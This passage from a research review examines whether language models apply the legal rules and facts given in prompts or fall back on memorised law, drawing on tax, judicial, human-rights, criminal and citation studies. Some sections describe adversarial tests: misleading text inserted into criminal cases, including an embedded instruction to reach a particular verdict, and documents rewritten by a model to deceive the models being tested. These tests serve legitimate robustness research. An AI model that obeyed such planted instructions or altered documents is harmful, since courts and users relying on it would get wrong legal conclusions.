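| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 84 | 85 | 73 | 82 | 77 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 73 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| o1 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 72 | 70 | 65 | 62 |
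| o4-mini | 97 | 85 | 85 | 79 | 59 | 65 | 47 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 49 | 30 | 51 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 85 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 84 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 84 | 86 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Average, direct answers | 93.2 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
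| Average, with Prolog | 94.1 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

On the true-or-false questions, accuracy fell by the same amount, about 10 points, whether the rule or the case changed. Kordjamshidi and colleagues take the falls as a sign that memorisation had inflated the original scores. But relying on a remembered rule can't explain the fall after a case change, because the original rule still applied.

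Either remembered answers or harder questions could explain this. For the changed cases, the researchers created false claims by moving the correct tax up or down by about 1% to 5%. If Alice owed $8,740, a false claim might put her tax at $9,002. A model that made a small calculation error, or only estimated the tax, would have difficulty rejecting that claim.

The rule-change scores are also surprisingly similar for models that differ so much in ability. All 12 models scored between 80% and 85%, although their accuracy on tax amounts under the same altered rules ranged from 6% to 77%. Some of the altered questions may have a flaw that affects every model. The correct answers come from running the Prolog version of the altered statutes, so if the text and the program differ anywhere, a model that reads the text correctly would lose points. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, which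 makes this less likely. The dataset is public, so anyone could test whether all the models miss the same questions.

Models that recognised more of SARA in the contamination quiz tended to lose more accuracy when both the rule and the case changed. Across the nine models in the table that also took the quiz, the correlation between the lowest contamination estimate and the loss of accuracy is 0.79. Most of that correlation comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest contamination and lost no accuracy, but started at only 80%. Without them, the correlation is 0.38.

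The tax amounts are a better test of whether models applied a remembered rule, and they show much less evidence of this. Changing only the rule lowered average accuracy by about two points, compared with five points after a case change. Three models did better under the altered rules. Most of the average loss came from Claude Opus 4, and the combined accuracy of the other 11 models fell from 59.1% to 58.5%.

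Claude Opus 4's results, however, look much like those of a model that relies on remembered rules. Under the original statutes, it got 49% of the amounts right on the original cases and 51% on the changed ones. Under the altered statutes, it got 30% and 34%. The study doesn't report the wrong amounts, which could confirm this explanation. If they matched the tax due under the original statutes, the model was probably using the rules it remembered, while a wide scatter would suggest that it had trouble with the calculation.

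Paraphrasing had almost no effect. Average accuracy on the questions without calculation fell from 88.8% to 88.2%, so the models probably didn't rely much on memory of the exact wording for those questions.

### Separating arithmetic from recall

When a model gets a tax amount wrong, it may have used the wrong rule or made a mistake in the calculation. The Prolog comparison helps distinguish these errors because the model doesn't do the calculation. The model translates the facts of a case into Prolog, for example that Alice had income of 50000 at the end of 2017. A program then combines these facts with the hand-coded statutes and calculates the tax.

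GPT-4o got 10% of the original tax amounts right on its own, but 82% when it translated the facts for the program. The statutes in the prompt were close to the real ones, so a conflict between remembered and supplied law can't explain many of the errors it made on its own. It could extract the facts from the case but usually couldn't work through the steps needed to calculate the tax from them.

With Prolog, the average score on the true-or-false questions with numbers stayed above 92% in every variant. The program applied the altered rules, so this result doesn't show that the models had become better at applying them. Because people had checked the program's version of the statutes, the models' memory of tax law could not affect the rules. The method therefore can't show whether a model would have used a remembered rule without the program.

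The Prolog scores also give a rough idea of how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to the rule. When only the statutes changed, the models had the same cases to translate, so their translations should not have been affected. Yet o4-mini's accuracy on tax amounts with Prolog fell from 85% to 69%, and the average fell by more than three points, which is more than the direct answers fell after the same rule change. A difference of a few points between variants is therefore weak evidence of recall, and even Claude Opus 4's 19-point fall would be more convincing if the researchers had repeated the test.

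On the questions that involved no calculation, models were less accurate when they used Prolog (78.6%) than when they answered directly (88.8%), because a program can't correct a poor translation of the facts.

Prolog's advantage is much less reliable when the model has to translate the statutes as well. Jurayj and colleagues tested this on SARA's 100 tax calculations. With Prolog, OpenAI's o3 improved from 56 correct answers to 75, but GPT-5 fell from 76 to 53 and DeepSeek-R1 from 74 to 38. Many of the remaining questions got no answer because the program failed to run or took more than 10 seconds. The model's memory can also still affect the result. If the model writes a remembered tax threshold into the program instead of the one in the prompt, Prolog will calculate the wrong tax even though its arithmetic is correct.

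Jurayj and colleagues also supplied the hand-coded statutes, along with five similar cases that people had already translated. Once GPT-4.1 no longer had to translate the law, its wrong answers fell from 31 to 1, while its correct answers went from 39 to 38. It still left most questions unanswered.

### New cases under ordinary rules

Other evidence suggests that models can apply a rule to cases they have never seen. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026; first released in 2025) looks at how people and models decide whether someone has broken a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer who brings a badly behaved monkey violates the purpose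 but not the wording.

These examples had been online for some time, so a model might have memorised how people judged them. The researchers therefore wrote new versions after the models' training cutoffs. They replaced the guide dog with a well-behaved service dog and the monkey with a squawking parrot. They also wrote new versions of the examples for rules against vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. They compared the answers of 115 people, given on a seven-point scale, with those of Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on the same scale.

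Both the wording and the purpose of the rule affected every model's answers to the new cases, as they did for people. Unexpectedly, people gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new cases than in the old ones, with its effect falling from 3.08 to 2.78, and all four models shifted in the same direction. No published data on the new cases existed for the models to copy.

In a follow-up with four newer and smaller models, the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The models' average judgments still correlated strongly with people's (median about 0.91). By then the new cases were online too, so the follow-up can't rule out memorisation the way the original experiment could.

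Another experiment tested whether models copy the effect of time pressure on people. Earlier research had found that people rely more on a rule's purpose when they have four seconds to answer, and more on its wording after a forced delay of 15 seconds. The researchers gave the models the same instructions, which shouldn't affect a model that answers with a single token, because it does the same amount of computation either way. The instructions had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini and Claude partly followed the human pattern, but for cases that violated only the purpose, Claude moved in the opposite direction to people.

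When the researchers repeated this with the four newer models, the time instructions affected all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed in the same direction as people's. This could come from memory of the published results, but a model might also respond to the instruction by answering as a hurried person would.

The study is good evidence that models do more than repeat published answers to published examples. It is weaker evidence about interference from common rules, because the rules it uses are ordinary. Many restaurants ban dogs, for example, and nothing a model has learned about restaurants contradicts the ban. The results are compatible with Doyle and Tucker's, because a model may handle new facts well under a familiar kind of rule and still do badly when the prompt contains a rule that conflicts with the usual one.

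The new cases also closely follow the structure of the old ones. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) argues from tests on logic puzzles that a strict choice between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse for newer models. It treats memorisation as the extreme case of matching a problem to a familiar template. A model that has learned how people judge the monkey could apply the same template to the parrot without having seen the parrot case.

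A harder version of the restaurant test would reverse the familiar rule. For example, a dog café might admit only customers who bring a dog, so that its resident dogs have company. A customer without a dog would break this rule, and one with a dog would not. If models often gave the opposite answers, but correctly applied an equally simple rule that conflicted with nothing familiar, the most likely explanation would be interference from the familiar rule.

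## Does the decision change when the facts or precedents supplied change?

Courts settle most disputes by applying an established rule to the facts and comparing the case with earlier decisions. Researchers can therefore keep the rule fixed and change a detail of the case, such as where an accident happened or which side a precedent supports. If a model bases its decision on the case materials, the decision should change when the altered detail matters legally and otherwise stay the same.

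In the deposit case, where the limit is 21 days, moving the payment from day 20 to day 25 should make the landlord late, but changing the tenant's job from nurse to banker should make no difference. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that always finds for the tenant will never change its answer over an irrelevant detail, and a model that answers at random will change its answer about half the time when a relevant fact changes.

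### Two changes in one experiment

Suppose a model has to decide an appeal against a criminal conviction. The researchers vary whether precedent supports the conviction or the defendant, and whether the defendant is described sympathetically or unsympathetically. This gives four versions of the case, and they run each one 100 times. The table shows, with invented figures, how often the model upholds the conviction in each version.

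| Description of the defendant | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent supports the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | 90% | 30% |
| Sympathetic | 80% | 20% |

The effect of the precedent is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the description is the average difference between the rows:

Precedent: ((90 − 30) + (80 − 20))/2 = 60 percentage points

Description: ((90 − 80) + (30 − 20))/2 = 10 percentage points

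If the researchers had compared only the top left and bottom right versions, they would have found a 70-point gap but could not have told how much each cause contributed.

Comparing the four versions also shows whether the effect of a sympathetic description depends on the precedent. The description might make no difference when precedent clearly supports the conviction but a large difference when it doesn't, and averaging over the two precedents would hide this. A model that repeated the real outcome of the case would give about the same result in all four versions.

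### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run on 31 US federal judges and, separately, on law students. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real prosecution at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant.

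According to a commentary by Rapoport, GPT-4o and the judges received the same packet, which contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The packet is closer to what a real court has than the paragraph of facts used in many experiments.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. The students had shown the same pattern, while the judges had done the opposite and responded to the sympathetic portrayal. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist judge", meaning one who follows the legal rules and ignores other considerations.

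Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of these attempts. In one, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

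The comparison with judges is based on only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions, so a single judge could change a version's result by 12 or 13 percentage points. Researchers can run a model as often as they like, but more runs only measure its behaviour in this one appeal more precisely. They don't show how it would respond to other precedents or to a different reason for sympathy.

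### The precedent and the habit of following it

GPT-4o may have learned about both the real case and the earlier experiment during training, but whatever it remembered was the same in every version. Memory alone therefore can't explain why its decisions changed with the precedent. Since only the materials differed, its decisions depended on them.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o used the holding in the packet or retrieved it from its weights based on the precedent's name, because replacing one real precedent with another would change the decision either way. A researcher could tell these apart by keeping the precedent's name but reversing its holding in the packet. The decision should then change only if the model used the holding in the packet.

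Training also affects which of the supplied materials influence a model's decision. GPT-4o's packet contained a precedent and a description of the defendant, but only the precedent influenced the decision. Even an explicit instruction to consider sympathy did not change this.

A model's written reasons can't establish which parts of the supplied materials it used. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it wasn't clear that the reasons AI systems give are what motivates their decisions. Comparing a model's decisions across versions of a case doesn't rely on those reasons.

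### Car accidents across state lines

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the same two researchers gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem, which other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. The participant acts as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decides whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a lawsuit over a car accident, which is called a choice-of-law question.

Wyoming traditionally uses a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment varied the court's state, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. The table gives the results reported in *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends.

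| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The question has only two possible answers. If Kansas is correct in half of the versions and Nebraska in the other half, a model that always answers "Kansas" scores 50%. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout are what we would expect from models whose answers didn't depend on the place of the accident. A model that applied Wyoming's rule correctly and got every South Dakota case wrong would also score 50%, so the results for each version would be more informative than the total.

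The judges' 52% is about 32 of 61, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 65%. Their departures from the law were not necessarily mistakes, since a flexible standard leaves judges some discretion. Computertrends reports that the researchers think apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a morally or socially wrong result.

Only two of the seven models in the table applied the governing rules with complete consistency and without mistakes, which counts against treating strict rule-following as a general property of AI. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, did no better than a coin toss. The University of Chicago Law School report of Posner's lecture therefore overstates the result when it says that AI models in this experiment applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

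To score 100%, GPT-5 had to take the facts of each version from the prompt. The earlier study may have been in its training data, but it would still have needed the prompt to distinguish the versions. The result is therefore good evidence that its decisions depended on the supplied facts.

It is much weaker evidence about where GPT-5 got the rule. Choice-of-law textbooks all explain that some states apply the law of the place where the accident happened, so GPT-5 could have recalled the rule without the materials. As with the deposit paid on day 35, only a version with an altered rule could show whether GPT-5 relied on memory or the materials.

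### The same contract in different models

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave different models identical scenarios about "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract because paying compensation costs less than keeping the promise. The rate at which models recommended a breach ranged from 3.9% to 100%.

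Rizner and Krzus also changed the contract by adding a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for a breach. This raised the share of recommendations to breach by an average of 8.9 percentage points. They compare this to how people can treat such a clause as the price of an option to break the promise. A careful adviser might reasonably respond to the clause too, because it affects what a breach costs.

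The 96-point gap between models shows that what a model learned in training can strongly affect its advice even when the case materials are identical, but it doesn't show what the models learned. They may have absorbed different accounts of contract law, or their developers may have trained them to give more or less weight to keeping promises. The gap is also the difference between two extremes, while the 8.9 points are an average, so we can't use these figures to calculate how much of the advice came from memory and how much from the contract.

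Telling the models to act as an attorney shifted their advice in opposite directions depending on the model family. A researcher who tested only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about models in general.

### Giving the model the court's doctrine

Researchers can also keep the facts the same and vary how much law the prompt contains. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) did this in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, using European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. The models had to decide whether the country had violated Article 11 and justify the decision.

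The facts came from summaries that the court's registry sends to the parties before the judges decide, so they can't reveal the outcome the way the facts in a finished judgment can.

Each model received the facts in six versions of the prompt:

- the facts alone
- the facts with an outline of the court's four steps, which are whether Article 11 applies, whether the state interfered, whether it was justified, and what follows
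- the facts with passages from the court's guide to Article 11 that a search program had selected as relevant
- the facts with material from a database that links each legal step to its questions and precedents
- the facts with the guide passages and the database material side by side
- the facts with an outline that GPT-5 had written from both sources

The last four versions are forms of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt.

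The models did well when given only the facts, and adding the retrieved material brought both their decisions and their reasons significantly closer to the court's. Adding the legal test to the prompt did not help GPT-5.4 on the free-expression cases. The free-expression study was small, and the main analysis by Engel and colleagues covers only 13 cases, so neither can measure small effects well.

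The 13 cases were decided after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but the newer models may have seen the decisions in training. Engel and colleagues argue that the effect of adding doctrine is still informative for those models, because a model that had memorised nearly all the outcomes would get nearly all of them right from the facts alone.

This argument works for near-perfect memory but is less convincing for partial memory. A passage about banned demonstrations might help a model recall a judgment it has partly memorized, just as longer prompts made more of *Beloved* extractable. The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore stronger evidence that the doctrine itself helped.

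Even for those two models, the materials could include text that another model recalled from memory. When the program retrieves material from the database, a language model filters it and adds summaries of the precedents from its own knowledge before the model deciding the case reads it.

The GPT-5 outline has a similar weakness. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, nearly a year after GPT-4o's, so it may include some of the outcomes. The researchers designed the outline to contain no predictions, but it identified the questions most likely to decide the case, and that choice could have hinted at the outcome. The court's guide is a 2025 edition, so it also needs checking for references to the 13 decisions.

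Engel and colleagues used a language model to compare the tested models' reasons with the court's on eight criteria, including legal accuracy and the quality of the precedents. A higher score might mean that a tested model followed the doctrine, or that it used the court's vocabulary to defend a decision it would have reached anyway, a possibility the researchers discuss. The improvement in outcomes suggests that the doctrine did more than supply vocabulary. But all the doctrine was genuine, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have followed doctrine that conflicted with what they remembered.

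### Relevant and irrelevant changes in criminal cases

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test built from Chinese criminal cases. The model reads the facts and names the articles of the criminal code that apply. It should name different articles after a legally relevant change and the same ones after an irrelevant change. The paper defines "invariance" as the share of answers that stay the same after an irrelevant change.

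Researchers wrote 8,000 pairs of short cases to test legally relevant changes. In one bribery case, the altered version adds that the suspect surrendered, so Article 67, which covers voluntary surrender, now applies. GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of articles for 69% of the changed cases.

For the irrelevant changes, GPT-5.2's invariance was only 6%. The researchers made these changes by adding text designed to mislead the model, such as an invented legal authority, an instruction to reach a particular verdict, or text that imitated the format of an answer. A court should want a model to resist such text, because a party could put it in a brief, but the result doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would change its answer after a neutral edit, such as a harmless rewording.

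The two figures also come from different cases. The short cases averaged 135 Chinese characters and fewer than two applicable articles. The misleading text was added to real cases that were several times longer and averaged four or five applicable articles. An answer counts as changed if it adds or drops a single article, even if the rest stays the same.

GPT-5.2 also rarely got the complete set of articles right in the real cases, even without misleading text. Of the cases it got exactly right at first, 56.25% became wrong after the text was added. The cases it got right both times made up 0.82% of the total. If both figures cover the same cases, the share it got right at first was

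0.0082/(1 − 0.5625) = 0.019

or about 2%. Most of the changes must therefore have been from one wrong set of articles to another. It would help to know how often GPT-5.2 changes its answer when it receives exactly the same case twice.

The relevant changes have a different weakness. The edit to the bribery case adds an intermediary and a benefit as well as the surrender. If the model's answer changes, the researcher can't tell which of the three caused it. Adding them one at a time would be a better test of dependence.

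The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the facts of the real cases, but it had to work out which articles applied. When it responds correctly to a changed fact, it may therefore be combining that fact from the prompt with an article it recalled, much as a judge who knows the code does.

Chen and colleagues also built a system, LexGuard, that stores the statutes as formal rules so that it relies less on the model's memory of the law. Two copies of a language model, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, pick out facts and propose articles. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet the conditions of each article. The rules don't include a defendant's wealth or ethnicity, so the logic program can't use them.

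With GPT-5.2 as its language model, LexGuard named the right set of articles for 77% of the relevant changes, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 alone. Its invariance rose to 26%, so misleading text still changed about three-quarters of its answers. The language model chooses which facts and articles to pass to the logic program, so misleading text can affect the result before any checking.

### Good materials, poor reasoning

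A wrong decision may be unrelated to memory, as GPT-3's mistakes with nonsense statutes showed. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for poor reasoning by giving them everything they needed to solve a problem about precedents.

The study used a simplified description of American trade secret law. Each case is a list of "factors", typical facts that favour one side. A diagram links the factors to broader legal concerns and marks each link as strong or weak. The models had to find differences between a new case and a precedent that were important enough to justify a different outcome.

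Suppose the owner of a secret recipe won an earlier case against a competitor who had signed a confidentiality agreement. In the new case, there is no agreement. This difference is a distinction because the new case lacks a fact that favoured the winner of the earlier one.

The owner in the new case can play down the missing agreement if another fact supports the claim that the competitor had a duty to keep the recipe secret, such as the competitor knowing that it was confidential. But suppose this fact is only weakly linked to the duty, and the owner had also waived confidentiality, which is strongly linked to it and favours the competitor. Under the study's rules, the waiver blocks the weaker fact. Nothing else supports the owner on this point, so the missing agreement is a significant distinction.

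The researchers set three tasks of 253 problems each. They generated the cases by combining factors and computed the correct answers with a program, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes.

Every model got all the problems right when it only had to list the distinctions between two cases. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Given one distinction and asked whether a lawyer could emphasise it or play it down, these five scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5). Their scores fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair of cases. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored highest on this last task, but a version of Qwen3 without the extra reasoning got none of these problems right.

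Part of this fall comes from the scoring, which counts the whole list as wrong if it contains one mistake. The example that Zhang and colleagues analyse in detail has four distinctions to assess. If Qwen3 assessed each one correctly 79% of the time, as it did in the previous task, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 38% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 34%.

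GPT-5's result is harder to explain this way. At 92% accuracy on each distinction, it should get all four right about 72% of the time, yet it scored below Qwen3. The comparison is rough because the tasks used different problems, but GPT-5 seems to have had particular trouble combining the steps.

In one of these problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the materials and correctly identified all four distinctions, but it missed a link in the diagram. It concluded that nothing in the precedent supported one legal issue, although one of the listed factors did. It therefore counted a distinction as significant when the other side could have played it down.

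Models in the study wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the task with a single distinction, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Harder problems probably take longer and also produce more mistakes, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors. Qwen3 also did much better with extended reasoning than without it.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The task is also more like a formal puzzle than a court case, and lawyers might make mistakes with the same diagram. But the result affects how to read the other experiments in which researchers change the facts, because an unchanged decision could mean that the model overlooked the link that makes the changed fact important, not that it repeated a remembered outcome.

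Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same weakness may be harder to see in ordinary legal writing. In areas common in the training data, a model might adapt a solution it remembers and appear to reason well.

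## What happens when the materials contradict the model's memory or omit the right authority?

In most of the tests so far, the law in the prompt was correct, or the model was told to treat it as correct. But a real case file may contain an outdated statute or a brief that misstates a precedent, or lack the decision that settles the dispute. A model that relies on such a file can reach the wrong result even if it reasons well and remembers the right law.

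### Two opposite errors

A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The model can then answer from memory when the document is correct, or follow the document when its memory is correct.

Suppose the deposit statute used to allow landlords 30 days, and the legislature shortened this to 21 after the model's training ended. The prompt contains the amended statute, but the model learned the old one. In a second case, the limit has always been 21 days and the model learned this in training, but the prompt contains only a brief in which the landlord claims the limit is 30. Both landlords paid on day 25, so both were late.

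| What the model does | Amended statute in the prompt | Brief that misstates the law |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the prompt | Late (correct) | On time (wrong) |
| Always follows its memory | On time (wrong) | Late (correct) |

A model that always favors the prompt, or always favors its memory, will get some conflicts wrong. If the prompt is correct in 80% of conflicts, a model that always follows it will use the wrong law in the other 20%. To do better, the model needs evidence about the particular document. A judge would notice that a legislature published one text and a party to the lawsuit wrote the other, check the dates, and read what the opposing side wrote. A model can use the same clues if the prompt includes them.

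*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a position paper, sets five requirements for the authority behind a legal claim: it must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current on the relevant date, have the legal status the AI system attributes to it, and support the claim. If any requirement isn't met, the system should narrow its answer, ask a question, warn the user, correct the mistaken premise or decline to answer.

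The low scores on minority rules may come from models following the law they remember over a correct document. Testing for the opposite error, where a model follows a wrong document, requires questions the model can already answer correctly from memory.

### Misleading documents in EU law and medicine

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven models in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. "Sycophancy" usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user, but here it means deferring to a document that looks authoritative.

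The researchers built 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union legal acts published between 1953 and 2025. Each question concerns how one act affects the other, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. For comparison, they used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

Each model answered the questions in three conditions. Its score with no documents measured how much it could recall, and its score with the correct documents measured how well it used supplied text. Its score with altered documents measured whether it kept to a correct answer when the text supported a different one.

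To make the altered documents, the researchers split each text into passages and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview rewrite them one at a time. In the legal texts, it changed when rules took effect, where they applied, their exceptions, or which act took precedence. It also added side information that suggested a wrong reading. In the medical texts, it changed details such as symptoms, test results and patient characteristics. The new passages led to a wrong answer through several steps without ever stating it outright. The prompt allowed models to discount text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

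The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law: no documents | Law: correct | Law: altered | Medicine: no documents | Medicine: correct | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
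| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

With altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on the legal questions, so the documents must have drawn them towards particular wrong answers. The effect was strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash on implied repeal, where a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 98.8% with the correct documents to 4.7% with the altered ones.

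A model can score low with misleading documents partly because it couldn't have answered some of the questions from memory anyway. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B could answer only about half of the legal questions correctly, allowing for lucky guesses. If it had kept all those correct answers and got every other question wrong, it would still have scored about 50% with the misleading documents. It scored 13.4%, so the documents must have changed many of its answers from right to wrong.

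Models earned marks for the same behaviour in the test with altered tax statutes, because the prompt told them to follow the supplied law. Molfetta and colleagues gave no such instruction and counted the behaviour as wrong. Together, the two tests suggest that models often follow the supplied law whether or not they should.

Altering 20% of the context was enough to make GPT-OSS 20B less accurate on the legal questions than it was with no documents. It answered 35.7% correctly with 20% altered and 14.8% with all of it altered.

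### Are stronger models easier to mislead?

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled than smaller ones. Their results only partly support each claim.

With altered documents, only three of the seven models did worse in law than in medicine, and the other four did better. The researchers also wrote the legal questions to require the source documents, whereas the medical questions already describe the patient. Correct documents therefore raised accuracy by 21 to 36 percentage points in law and by 3 or less in medicine.

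GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B did about equally badly with altered legal documents, and the larger Qwen model resisted them slightly better than the smaller one. Most of the apparent effect of model size comes from Llama-3.1 8B, which resisted them best. Llama also made the least use of correct legal documents, so it may be less influenced by documents in general.

The study's index of deference hides this. If G is a model's accuracy with correct documents and M is its accuracy with altered ones, the index is

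1 − (G − M)/(1 − M) = (1 − G)/(1 − M)

The right-hand side is the error rate with correct documents divided by the error rate with altered ones, and a lower value is meant to show more deference. It is 32.0/68.2, or 47%, for Llama and 7.5/86.6, or 9%, for GPT-OSS 120B. But most of that gap comes from Llama's errors with correct documents. If Llama had made as few of those errors as GPT-OSS 120B, and its error rate with altered documents had stayed the same, its index would have been 7.5/68.2, or 11%.

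The altered texts are also a worst case, because a capable model wrote them to deceive. An honest but outdated brief might mislead models less often, or more often, since its statement of the law was once correct and may match the models' memory.

### Reading remembered law into a document

Memory can also affect an answer when nothing in the prompt contradicts what the model remembers. A model may say that a judgment contains a correct point of law when it doesn't.

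In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested for this with 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. They gave seven models the full text of a decision and a short claim about it, like the notes lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. Each model had to classify the claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it, or impossible to settle from it. A language model generated most of the 3,396 claims, including false ones that reversed the outcome or attributed the majority's view to a dissent. Other claims added a plausible detail or precedent that the decision didn't mention.

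Six of the seven models classified at least 90% of the claims correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reached 97%. The models were better at detecting contradictions than omissions. Across all seven, they labeled 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims the decision didn't settle. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled 49% of the unsettled claims as supported.

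The researchers read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some contained very small changes, such as one name swapped for another. In others, the models seemed to have filled a gap from memory. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section does cover leaving the scene of such an accident, so models that had learned New York law often marked the claim as supported.

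Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. The claim is true, and a lawyer who knew the section number might accept it. It is wrong under the test's rules because a reader with only the decision could not confirm it. Other cases would be more harmful, for instance if a legislature had renumbered the section and the model gave the old meaning.

Demir and Canbaz don't report how many of the 27 errors fit this pattern. A model with no memory of New York law would also make these errors if it tended to accept plausible claims. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the section number in the decision with that of an unrelated offence. A model that used its memory of the section should then reject the claim, while one that accepts anything plausible would still call it supported.

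### Choosing when no choice is right

A file can also mislead by leaving out the authority that matters. Ideally, a model would then abstain by saying that none of the available authorities fits.

Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a dataset where a model picks a cited case's missing holding from a list of five. He added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so the sixth option became the right answer.

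One passage says it is not the court's role "at this stage" to introduce a remedy that looks better in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. When the true holding was removed from the options, all six generative models, which write their answers as text, chose a holding about remedies that a party had not sought in time. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

In the table, the first column of figures covers the 1,670 questions with no correct holding, and the second covers the other 3,644.

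| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when the correct holding was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
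| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
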